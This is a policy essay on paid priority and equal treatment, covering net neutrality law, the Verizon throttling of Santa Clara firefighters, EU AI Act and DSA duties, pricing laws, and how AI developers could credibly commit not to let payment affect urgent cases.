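Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, is the main test of an outright ban on paid priority. In 2015 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) prohibited providers from blocking traffic, slowing it down or engaging in "paid prioritization". A video service could no longer pay a provider to carry its films ahead of a rival's. The ban covered payments from third parties such as websites, so a household could still pay its provider for a faster connection.

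The rules depended on how the FCC classified broadband. The law lets the FCC treat providers of a "telecommunications service", which carries data unchanged, as common carriers that must charge reasonable and nondiscriminatory rates. It can't do this to providers of an "information service", which lets customers do things such as store and retrieve data. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, reversed this in a repeal that took effect in June 2018, and restored the classification in 2024.

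Appeals judges had upheld both the 2015 rules and the repeal, because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024. On 2 January 2025, three Sixth Circuit judges interpreted the law for themselves in *In re MCP No. 185*, concluded that broadband is an information service, and set aside the 2024 rules. They ruled on the FCC's powers, not on whether fast lanes do harm, so Congress could still ban them.

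States can also restrict paid priority. A court had earlier struck down the FCC's attempt to override state net neutrality laws, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC's Net Neutrality Proceeding Too Narrow, Vague to Address Remand*. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that those laws stayed in effect after the 2025 ruling.

California's 2018 law bans internet providers from selling priority and from using some ways around that ban. According to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 1699* (2019), an analysis of a later bill, providers may not speed up or slow down particular websites or apps, take payment from third parties for priority, or charge websites for access to the provider's customers. They also may not exempt only selected apps from a customer's data limit, or sell a substitute for ordinary internet access in order to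 evade the rules.

A federal grant may stop California from enforcing this law. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accepted $1.4 billion in November to bring broadband to 270,000 people. The grant's terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules, and would last 14 years according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California sent the federal government a letter saying that the terms were vague and didn't override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. If the administration's view prevails, California won't be able to enforce the ban, though it will remain law.

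### The European exception for specialised services

The European Union's open internet regulation, which has applied since 2016, requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally, whoever sends or receives it. Providers may manage congestion, but not for commercial reasons. Subscribers can still choose among plans with different speeds and data allowances.

The regulation makes an exception for "specialised services", which need a level of quality that the ordinary internet can't guarantee. A link for remote surgery might qualify. A provider can charge for such a service only if:

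1. The service needs the special treatment to reach the required quality.
2. The network has enough capacity to carry it in addition to ordinary internet access.
3. The provider doesn't offer it as a replacement for ordinary access.
4. It doesn't make ordinary access less available or worse in general quality.

The last condition is unusual because it protects people who don't pay. It resembles the fixed-capacity test, but it concerns the general quality of everyone's access rather than each person's loss. Suppose a provider reserves a tenth of a full network for a paid gaming service. Ordinary users lose that tenth, so the service should fail the condition. If the provider first adds the same amount of capacity, the service may pass.

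The main weakness of these laws is that compliance is hard to measure. A provider could sell a service that works well over the ordinary internet by exaggerating the quality it needs. The provider also knows much more than the regulator about how full its network is and what it would have built anyway.

### Whether the feared fast lanes appeared

Supporters of net neutrality feared that the repeal of the federal ban would leave websites that couldn't pay with slower delivery. No large American internet provider has openly sold websites faster delivery since 2018. This is some evidence that the fears were exaggerated, but it doesn't show what providers would do under a permanent repeal. California and some other states had their own bans, and providers knew that a new administration might restore the federal one, as it did in 2024.

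The closest case came in early 2014, before the 2015 rules, when Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection to its network after months of poor streaming for Comcast's customers. Streaming speeds then rose sharply, though the companies disagreed about who had caused the congestion. The FCC said it would hear complaints about such connections between networks, but the 2015 ban didn't cover them, so a determined provider might have moved its charges there.

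Selective slowing was much more common than open sales of priority. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (2019), Fangfan Li and colleagues analysed just over a million paired tests that volunteers ran on their own connections in 183 countries and regions. In each test, an app replayed recorded traffic from a service such as YouTube, then sent the same amount of data in a disguised form, and compared the speeds. The researchers found that 30 providers in seven countries, including large American mobile companies that slowed video, treated traffic differently. The slowing affected particular kinds of content, and the tests couldn't show whether anyone had paid to avoid it.

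Mobile companies have also begun to sell fast lanes to subscribers, although the kind of fast lane that people feared has mostly failed to appear. In 2024 AT&T introduced Turbo, an add-on costing $7 a month that gives a phone a better connection when the network is busy. Unless AT&T adds capacity to match, other customers' data has to wait. Turbo would probably have been legal under the 2015 ban, because the subscriber pays and the boost applies to every app.

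A ban may also have drawbacks. Wolfgang Briglauer and colleagues, in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks* (2022), compared developed countries over time and found that net neutrality rules reduced investment in fibre networks. However, in Choi and Kim's model such rules could either raise or lower investment, and countries that adopt them may differ from others in ways that also affect investment.

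### Verizon and the Santa Clara firefighters

In the summer of 2018 the Santa Clara County Fire Department sent a command truck to help fight the Mendocino Complex fire, then the largest in modern California history. The truck used a Verizon connection to track crews and equipment. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), the department believed it had bought unlimited data. But Urgent Communications' *California county calls data throttling of firefighters ‘ridiculous’* reports that the plan let Verizon slow the connection after 25 gigabytes in a month, and that Verizon cut the speed to 1/200 of normal. At that speed, a map that normally loaded in three seconds would have taken ten minutes.

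The county's lawyer told Urgent Communications that the department moved to a $39.99 plan during more than a month of emails with Verizon, but Verizon slowed its service again. A Verizon representative then told the department to buy a plan that cost more than twice as much. The department did, and Verizon restored full speed.

In Santa Clara County's *Verizon Threatens Public Safety with Throttling, Calls It a “Customer Support Mistake”*, the fire chief, Anthony Bowden, said that Verizon kept throttling the fire department's service after learning that this was hindering emergency work. The county's lawyer said the throttling had "everything to do with net neutrality". Verizon denied this. KQED reports that Verizon admitted it should have restored full speed because the department was responding to an emergency.

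Verizon was mostly right about the specific bans. It slowed all of the truck's data, whichever website or app it came from, and no website had paid for priority. The 2015 rules would probably have allowed a plan with such a limit. But those rules also included a general standard of conduct, which might have given the county grounds for a complaint. The repeal removed that standard weeks before the fire.

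The case did show how a firm can sell relief from a restriction it controls. The amount of data used triggered the slowdown, whether or not the network was busy. If the network had capacity to spare, slowing the truck's connection helped no other customer. A promise to lift the limit in emergencies was also of little use when the staff answering the department's messages didn't act on it.

The slowdown didn't show that Verizon had deliberately exploited the fire. A court reviewing the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules called the slowdown "apparently accidental" and declined to consider it as evidence because it happened after the FCC's decision. But the court ordered the FCC to examine the repeal's effect on public safety, noting that the harm from blocking or throttling in an emergency can't be undone.

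The FCC stood by the repeal in *Restoring Internet Freedom; Bridging the Digital Divide for Low-Income Consumers* (2021), pointing to FirstNet, a network Congress created for emergency services. FirstNet can displace other traffic to make room for theirs, and more than 12,000 agencies and organisations subscribed to it. This priority is largely based on need, although the agencies pay for it. It works well for fire crews that subscribe, but it does little for a resident trying to load an evacuation map.

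California instead guaranteed a minimum of service. *AB 1699*, which became law in October 2019, prohibits a mobile provider from slowing a first responder's identified account after receiving a valid request. The prohibition lasts until the account is no longer in use for the emergency or the emergency ends, with an exception for reasonable network management. The law would have helped Santa Clara if someone at the department had known to make the request while organising the response to a fire.

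Another approach is to treat the word "unlimited" as a false promise. Members of Congress asked the FTC to investigate whether Verizon's conduct was unfair or deceptive, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Rep. Huffman demands investigation into data throttling during Mendocino Complex fires*. But a deception claim would fail against a company that described the limit clearly, even though the truck's data connection would have been just as slow.

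### Emergency calls and patients under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. Their developers will have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and check their data for harmful bias. The systems must keep records and let a person override them.

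Public bodies and private companies that provide public services, including hospitals and emergency services, will also have to assess how such a system would affect people's rights before they first use it. Anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation of the part AI played in it.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Systems already on the market by the new date may be exempt for longer if their makers don't change the design significantly.

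The act does not expressly forbid payment as a factor. If a private ambulance company sold a €10 monthly membership that moved callers up its list, the system's developer would have to consider the danger to callers without a membership, and could hardly describe a delayed response to a heart attack as a small risk. But developers generally carry out their own compliance checks for these systems, so nobody outside the developer's company has to approve the design before it goes on sale.

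Other laws might prohibit the membership. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on "property", among other grounds, so an assessment of how a system affects people's rights should consider whether it favours richer callers. But the charter mainly binds public authorities, and national health law would probably matter more to a private company.

The high-risk list also leaves out most systems where priority could be sold, including taxi dispatch, content moderation and the queue for an AI model's answers. Software that only sorts a private clinic's routine messages isn't on the list either, though other rules may apply if it counts as a medical device.

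### What platforms owe ordinary users

The Digital Services Act (DSA), under which the European Commission fined X over its checkmark, comes closer to a rule against favouring valuable accounts. Platforms must apply their own restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. They must handle reports of illegal content promptly and not arbitrarily. They must also let users complain about moderation decisions for free, handle those complaints in a "non-discriminatory" manner, and not leave the final decision on them to software alone.

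Suppose Meta answered subscribers' appeals within a day and everyone else's after three weeks. A regulator could argue this was discriminatory, because the difference had nothing to do with the merits of the appeals. Meta could reply that it treated everyone within each group alike and met its duties to both groups. The act doesn't mention payment, and its wording allows either view. It at least entitles people who don't pay to a complaint system with human involvement.

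The DSA also bears on advertisers with hundreds of strikes, because it requires platforms to warn and then suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. When deciding whether to suspend a user, a platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were, and what the user intended. A large advertiser could therefore cite the number of ads it runs in its defense, but not how much it spends.

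Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations. If a subscription strongly affects a post's position, users should be able to learn that from the platform's terms. The duty only requires a platform to disclose the advantage, and a platform could argue that a weaker boost isn't a main factor.

### Bots and limits on purchases

The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans people from bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or the order of sale. It also bans knowingly reselling tickets obtained this way. It applies to events such as concerts and plays at venues that hold more than 200 people.

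The FTC brought its first cases under the act in 2021, against three New York ticket brokers. It alleged they had used automated software and accounts in the names of other people, some of them invented. The brokers agreed to penalties of more than $31 million but paid only about $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. The four years without a case before then suggest that the law was hard to enforce or that enforcing it was a low priority.

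New York's 2024 law on restaurant reservations targets resale by barring third-party services from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without the restaurant's written agreement. Legislators probably weren't targeting agents that book one table for their user's own dinner, but an AI company that charged for bookings might have to argue that the law doesn't cover it.

Both laws protect the rules a seller chooses, whether or not those rules are fair. A concert promoter can sell early access to holders of a particular credit card, and a restaurant can charge more for its best tables or let one booking app sell them. Neither law covers campsites or swimming lessons. A family whose fast agent books one campsite, within the site's limit, breaks neither law.

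### Laws on algorithmic pricing

American states have recently passed laws on prices that depend on a customer's personal data, often called surveillance pricing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) counted more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. Few have become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes the main state laws:

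| State | Main rule | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York | Sellers must say when an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set a price | November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to charge a particular customer more for untaxed food | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services may not customise prices with personal data. Many other online sellers must disclose increases | July 2027 |
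| New Jersey | Sellers may not use personal data to vary the price of groceries | August 2027 |

California's new law addresses a different problem, competitors using a shared algorithm to coordinate their prices. New York's legislature has also passed a broader ban, but the governor had not received it by early September. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New York City's council voted 44 to 5 in November for its own ban on surveillance pricing, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Seattle had adopted a ban a month earlier.

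According to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*, New York State's notice requirement has survived a free-speech challenge from industry groups. At the federal level, the FTC proposed a policy in August under which hiding how personal data affects a price may break the law. The agency said it has no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances.

In states where they cover taxis, these laws would apply to an app that charged a rider more because her past trips showed she was always in a hurry. They might not apply to the Instacart price tests. Instacart said it assigned those prices at random, and a random price doesn't depend on anyone's data.

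The larger omission is that the pricing rules don't cover priority. A grocery service that charged everyone $4 for eggs but delivered to members first would comply, because the price is the same. Maryland's law also bars food sellers from using data about characteristics such as race to deny a customer an advantage that others get, but having paid for a membership isn't such a characteristic.

Most of the laws also make exceptions for loyalty schemes. A shop could raise the price of eggs from $4 to $5 and give members $1 off. Only non-members would pay more than before, but the shop could call the difference a discount. It would usually have to offer members the discount on equal terms.

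### What remains lawful if companies disclose it

Most of the paid priority that companies now sell appears to be lawful in the United States if they describe it honestly. A taxi company can move members up its queue, an AI company can answer higher-paying developers first, and a doctor can reserve quick appointments for patients who pay a membership fee. An assistant can earn a commission on what it recommends if it says so clearly. A marketplace could supply agents to both buyers and sellers and charge for the stronger ones.

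An American social network could also review reports from large advertisers before anyone else's, and might not have to disclose it. In the EU, this would be risky because of platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but no specific rule determines whether it is legal.

Existing laws cover physical risk only partly, since Germany's ban on weighing lives applies only when the danger is unavoidable. Many American states require drivers to leave at least three feet when they pass a cyclist. A carmaker whose cars normally left five feet could sell an upgrade that left three, saving the passenger time without breaking that rule. If the upgrade led to a crash, the cyclist might sue, but she would have to show that the extra two feet would have prevented or reduced the harm.

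Disclosure does little for the people who lose out in these cases, because it mostly reaches the customers who pay for priority. The EU's condition on specialised services comes closest to a remedy, because it is based on whether those services make service worse for ordinary users. A legislature could apply the same condition elsewhere by requiring companies that sell priority to publish ordinary customers' waiting times and show that the sales don't lengthen them.

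## How a developer can bind itself to equal treatment

A company can also limit paid priority without waiting for a law. A social network could promise that payment will never affect how soon it reads a death threat, and some people would choose it for that reason. But once customers depend on the service and would find it hard to leave, the company may also gain from breaking the promise.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the best plan to announce today isn't the best one to carry out later. In the standard account, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a government that says it won't build flood defences if people move onto a flood plain. People move there anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are built. Customers can doubt a company's promise for the same reason, even if its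 managers are sincere. An honest company therefore has its own reason to want a commitment, an arrangement that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible.

Suppose a company could earn $30 million a year by secretly selling priority in urgent cases, and would lose $20 million of business if customers found out. If they were certain to find out, a penalty of just over $10 million would make cheating unprofitable. If the chance of discovery were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million. A promise that outsiders can easily check therefore needs a much smaller penalty. The promise also has to be precise, because a company can deny breaking a vague one even after everyone knows what it did.

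### A sample promise

Under the promise below, the developer may offer paid tiers for speed and features, but payment may not affect how it handles urgent cases, enforces rules or responds to risks to other people.

| Clause | Loophole it closes |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The company may charge for faster answers, larger allowances and extra features, except where clauses 2 to 4 forbid it. | Abandoning the whole promise later because it rules out ordinary paid plans |
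| 2. It will handle urgent cases in order of expected harm, whatever anyone has paid, and start on each within an hour. A case is urgent if a reasonable reviewer would see a serious risk to someone's life or health. | Neglecting everyone's emergencies equally, or calling them routine |
| 3. It will apply the same rules, standard of evidence, penalties and appeals to every account. | Reviewing all posts equally fast but forgiving large advertisers more often |
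| 4. It will not sell anything that raises the risk of injury to people who haven't agreed to it, compared with the same service without the payment. | Protecting only customers, or pointing out that human drivers are worse |
| 5. "Payment" includes subscriptions, advertising, expected revenue and business partnerships, and any data that the company uses in their place. | Ignoring subscriptions but ranking people by past spending |
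| 6. An independent auditor will test the live system twice a year and publish separate results for each kind of case. | Showing the auditor unused code, or hiding a bad result in a good average |
| 7. The company will give a year's notice before weakening any clause, and pay $1,000 to each person whom a breach harms. | Changing the policy the day before breaking it |

Clause 2 is still open to dispute because the company may classify too few cases as urgent. The auditor should therefore also read a sample of the cases the company called routine.

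### Policies, contracts and charters

A public policy is the easiest kind of promise to make and to abandon. It has some legal force while it is in effect, because the FTC can act against an American company that deceives customers about what it does. But the company can usually replace the policy by announcing a new one.

A contract lets customers sue if the company breaks its promise of equal treatment. Most consumer terms allow the company to change them, as Waymo can with its Premier benefits, so the contract needs a fixed period during which the company can't change the promise. A contract with customers also leaves out people who may not have an account, such as the cyclist beside the car or the person threatened in a post. The company can name such people as beneficiaries with their own right to enforce the promise. The fixed payment in clause 7 would help them, because few people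 could prove their losses from a delay. However, a court may refuse to enforce a sum far above any likely loss.

An equal-treatment clause in the corporate charter is harder to change because an amendment normally needs the approval of both directors and shareholders. But shareholders would profit from dropping the clause. Some companies register in Delaware as public benefit corporations, whose charters name a public purpose. Customers can't sue to enforce that purpose, and shareholders generally need a substantial stake to do so. Giving an outside trust a veto over any change to the clause would be a stronger safeguard.

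### Keeping payment out of the decision

A company can keep payment status out of its allocation software by having a separate program remove each account's plan, spending and sales contacts before passing on a report. Nobody could then favour payers by changing one setting, although an engineer could reconnect the data.

Even if a developer hides payment status from the software, other data may reveal who pays. Subscribers might upload longer videos, for instance, or have older accounts. An auditor can look for such proxies by training a model to predict payment status from the inputs the software does receive. If half the accounts pay and the model is right 90% of the time, hiding payment status has achieved little.

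That result wouldn't prove that the software favours payers, because some inputs that reveal who pays are legitimate. A hospital's account probably pays, but its reports may deserve quick attention anyway. The auditor therefore also has to compare how the company treats real cases of equal urgency, as researchers did with the hospital software that ranked patients by cost. Published code is a poor substitute for this access. X's release, for example, left out the model and the weights that matter most.

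Payment can also affect a case before the software receives it. If subscribers can ask support staff to help them write a report, their reports will be clearer and may look more urgent. The company should offer that help to anyone reporting an emergency.

Separating revenue teams from safety teams protects the people who make the final decisions. The number of cases should determine the safety team's budget, and sales shouldn't affect its bonuses. Sales staff who want to discuss a customer's case should have to do so in writing, where an auditor can read it. Such a rule would have made it harder for Meta's staff to spare Chinese advertising agencies because of the "revenue impact". But both teams answer to the same chief executive, so separation protects better against everyday pressure than against a decision by top management.

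### How an auditor would test the promise

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 10% of non-payers' innocent posts but only 5% of payers'. In a paired test, an auditor would send matched innocent posts from both kinds of account and count the removals. Chance can produce a gap too, so the auditor has to choose error rates in advance. The usual choice is a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and an 80% chance of finding a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of posts needed in each tier is then

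*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.10, *p*₂ is 0.05 and *p̄* is their average, 0.075. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% power. The numerator is about 1.085 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the auditor needs about 434 posts in each tier. On average, the platform would remove 43 of the non-payers' posts and 22 of the payers'.

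With only 100 posts in each tier, the auditor would miss the same gap almost three times out of four. A company that wants a clean report has a reason to prefer a small sample, so the promise should fix the sample size in advance. Small gaps require large samples to detect, and telling 6% from 5% takes more than 8,000 posts in each tier.

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated, but a post that looks suspicious from one account will often look suspicious from the other. An auditor can use this by comparing the posts pair by pair. If the non-payer's copy were taken down every time the payer's was, about 155 pairs would be enough.

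The auditor's accounts should have similar ages and histories. Identical posts might trigger a spam filter, so the auditor should vary the wording and decide at random which account sends which version. The company mustn't know which accounts belong to the auditor, or it could treat them well, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less while the tests ran.

Fake emergency reports would take reviewers away from real ones, so to test clause 2 the auditor could instead run old reports through a copy of the ranking software, changing only what the sender pays. The auditor could then check the records of how long real cases waited.

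Even an audit with 434 posts in each tier would miss the gap 20% of the time. Two independent audits would both miss it only 4% of the time, which is a reason to test twice a year. The company can pay for the audits, but a regulator or another outside body should choose the auditor, who might otherwise go easy on the company to keep its business.

### What carmakers gave up

In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it later let other carmakers use the design free. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says the company opened the patent immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* reports that the belt has been credited with saving at least a million lives. That figure doesn't measure the effect of freeing the patent, because rivals might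 otherwise have paid for licences or designed good belts of their own.

Opening a patent is a strong commitment because a company can hardly take a design back once its rivals have built their cars around it. An AI company could do something similar by publishing its software for recognising urgent reports. It can't give away its reviewers' time in the same way, because it has to decide every day how to use that time.

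A company acting alone may also fear a rival that sells priority and uses the money to cut its prices. A joint agreement reduces that fear. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the American market agreed to make automatic emergency braking standard on almost all new cars by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, brokered the agreement with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The head of the National Safety Council said that including all models meant "safety isn't for just those who can afford it" (IIHS 2016).

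The agreement was easy to check. Each carmaker had to fit the brakes to at least 95% of its vehicles, and the brakes had to slow a car by at least 10 mph in one of two track tests or 5 mph in both. The carmakers put their commitment letters and yearly figures on a public website, and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports helped monitor them.

All 20 automakers had met the pledge's main target by August 2023, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). In the final year, General Motors went from 73% to 98% and Porsche from 70% to 96%, which suggests the deadline mattered. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the last company, Stellantis, has now met the target for heavier vehicles too.

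NHTSA reports that cars with automatic emergency brakes have 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* found that the brakes became more effective over time, and that versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. In 2023 IIHS expected the agreement to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but the agreement's own effect is less certain because nobody can observe how many cars would have had the brakes without it.

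The 95% target also had a loophole, because it applied to each company's whole production. General Motors met it in 2023 even though only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, which are especially dangerous to other people, had the brakes. An AI company could use a similar average to hide poor treatment of a small group, so clause 6 requires separate results for each group.

The carmakers' agreement gave people basic automatic emergency braking years before NHTSA's binding rule, which was due to apply from 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a November 2026 proposal to delay the rule until 2031. But the rule is much stricter than the agreement, and requires cars to avoid crashes at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in the dark. The agreement may also have reduced the pressure on NHTSA to require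 a better system.

Equal treatment would be harder to maintain than a physical safety feature such as a car's brakes, which the carmaker can't remove after selling the car. An AI company that stops selling priority gives up income every year and can start selling it again with a software update.

### Antitrust limits on joint promises

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An American engineers' society once forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the ban was illegal and rejected the society's safety argument. AI companies that agreed never to sell faster service, or agreed on a price for it, could expect a similar ruling.

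The braking agreement was easier to defend because it set a minimum, left prices alone and allowed each company to exceed it. AI companies could follow its example by publicly agreeing on how to define an urgent case and measure waiting times, while each sets its own prices for everything else. A joint ban on selling priority in emergencies would carry more legal risk. The US Justice Department gives opinions on proposed agreements, so companies could ask for one before signing.

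### Promises that weakened

Google's founders told investors in 2004 that the company took no payment for its search results or for inclusion in them. In 2012 Google began charging shops to appear in its product search, where listings had been free. It labelled the paid listings as sponsored and still didn't charge for ordinary web results. Google brought back free product listings in 2020.

In 2023, Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

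Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards it might need later were also more than any single company could achieve alone, and it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

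The old promise was weaker than many people had thought. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, and that the company hadn't corrected the impression that the pause was binding. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

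Williams and Freund at first criticized the change but came to think that an honest revision was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, along with published safety goals that it calls "nonbinding". Williams and Freund welcome the added transparency but note that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May. It publishes marked-up copies of them, so readers can at least see what has changed.

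Most of Anthropic's reasons wouldn't excuse a company that broke a promise of equal treatment. A company can keep payment out of urgent cases on its own, using existing methods. Pressure from competitors could be a genuine reason, because a rival that sells priority has more money to spend. A company that wants an exception for competitive pressure should put it in the main text of its promise and name the event that would trigger it.

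In its new policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. An AI company could likewise promise to match any rival's audited standard of equal treatment, without needing an agreement with that rival.

### What AI developers promise now

No large AI developer appears to have publicly promised that payment will never affect how it handles urgent cases, enforces its rules or responds to risks to third parties. The terms for paid tiers mostly describe what customers get. Developers' most specific promises about money concern advertising.

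Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out both sponsored links beside conversations with Claude and advertiser influence on Claude's answers. The ban on sponsored links is easy to check, because a single one would break it. Anthropic also recognizes the problem of time inconsistency, arguing that advertising tends to expand once a company has built it into its revenue targets. But the company allows that it may need to revisit the decision, and says that if it does, "we'll be transparent about our reasons for doing so". That commits it to explaining a change, but not to giving users notice or compensation.

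OpenAI accepts advertisements and promises that they won't influence ChatGPT's answers, a promise that is harder for an outsider to verify. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* lists related promises not to sell conversation data to advertisers or design the service to maximise engagement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a principle called "No other objectives" as a public commitment to write answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

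The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version in October 2026 with five central values, including minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that OpenAI also now lets users override the rule on controlling side effects, which they previously couldn't.

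Letting users set the rule aside could affect third parties, because the user who does so may not be the person who suffers. The man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list lost nothing. But the change may make little difference in practice, since users could already permit many side effects and OpenAI's absolute prohibitions remain the same. OpenAI also added a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

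KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even perfect compliance would not affect most paid priority, because the Model Spec guides what a model does with a request, while other systems determine whose request runs first and whose report a person reads.

Large customers are in the best position to negotiate stronger commitments. A city that buys software for sorting emergency calls can insist on clauses 2 and 6 in the contract, choose the auditor itself and withhold payment if the software fails the test. A person with a free account can't negotiate any of this and depends on what the company offers everyone.
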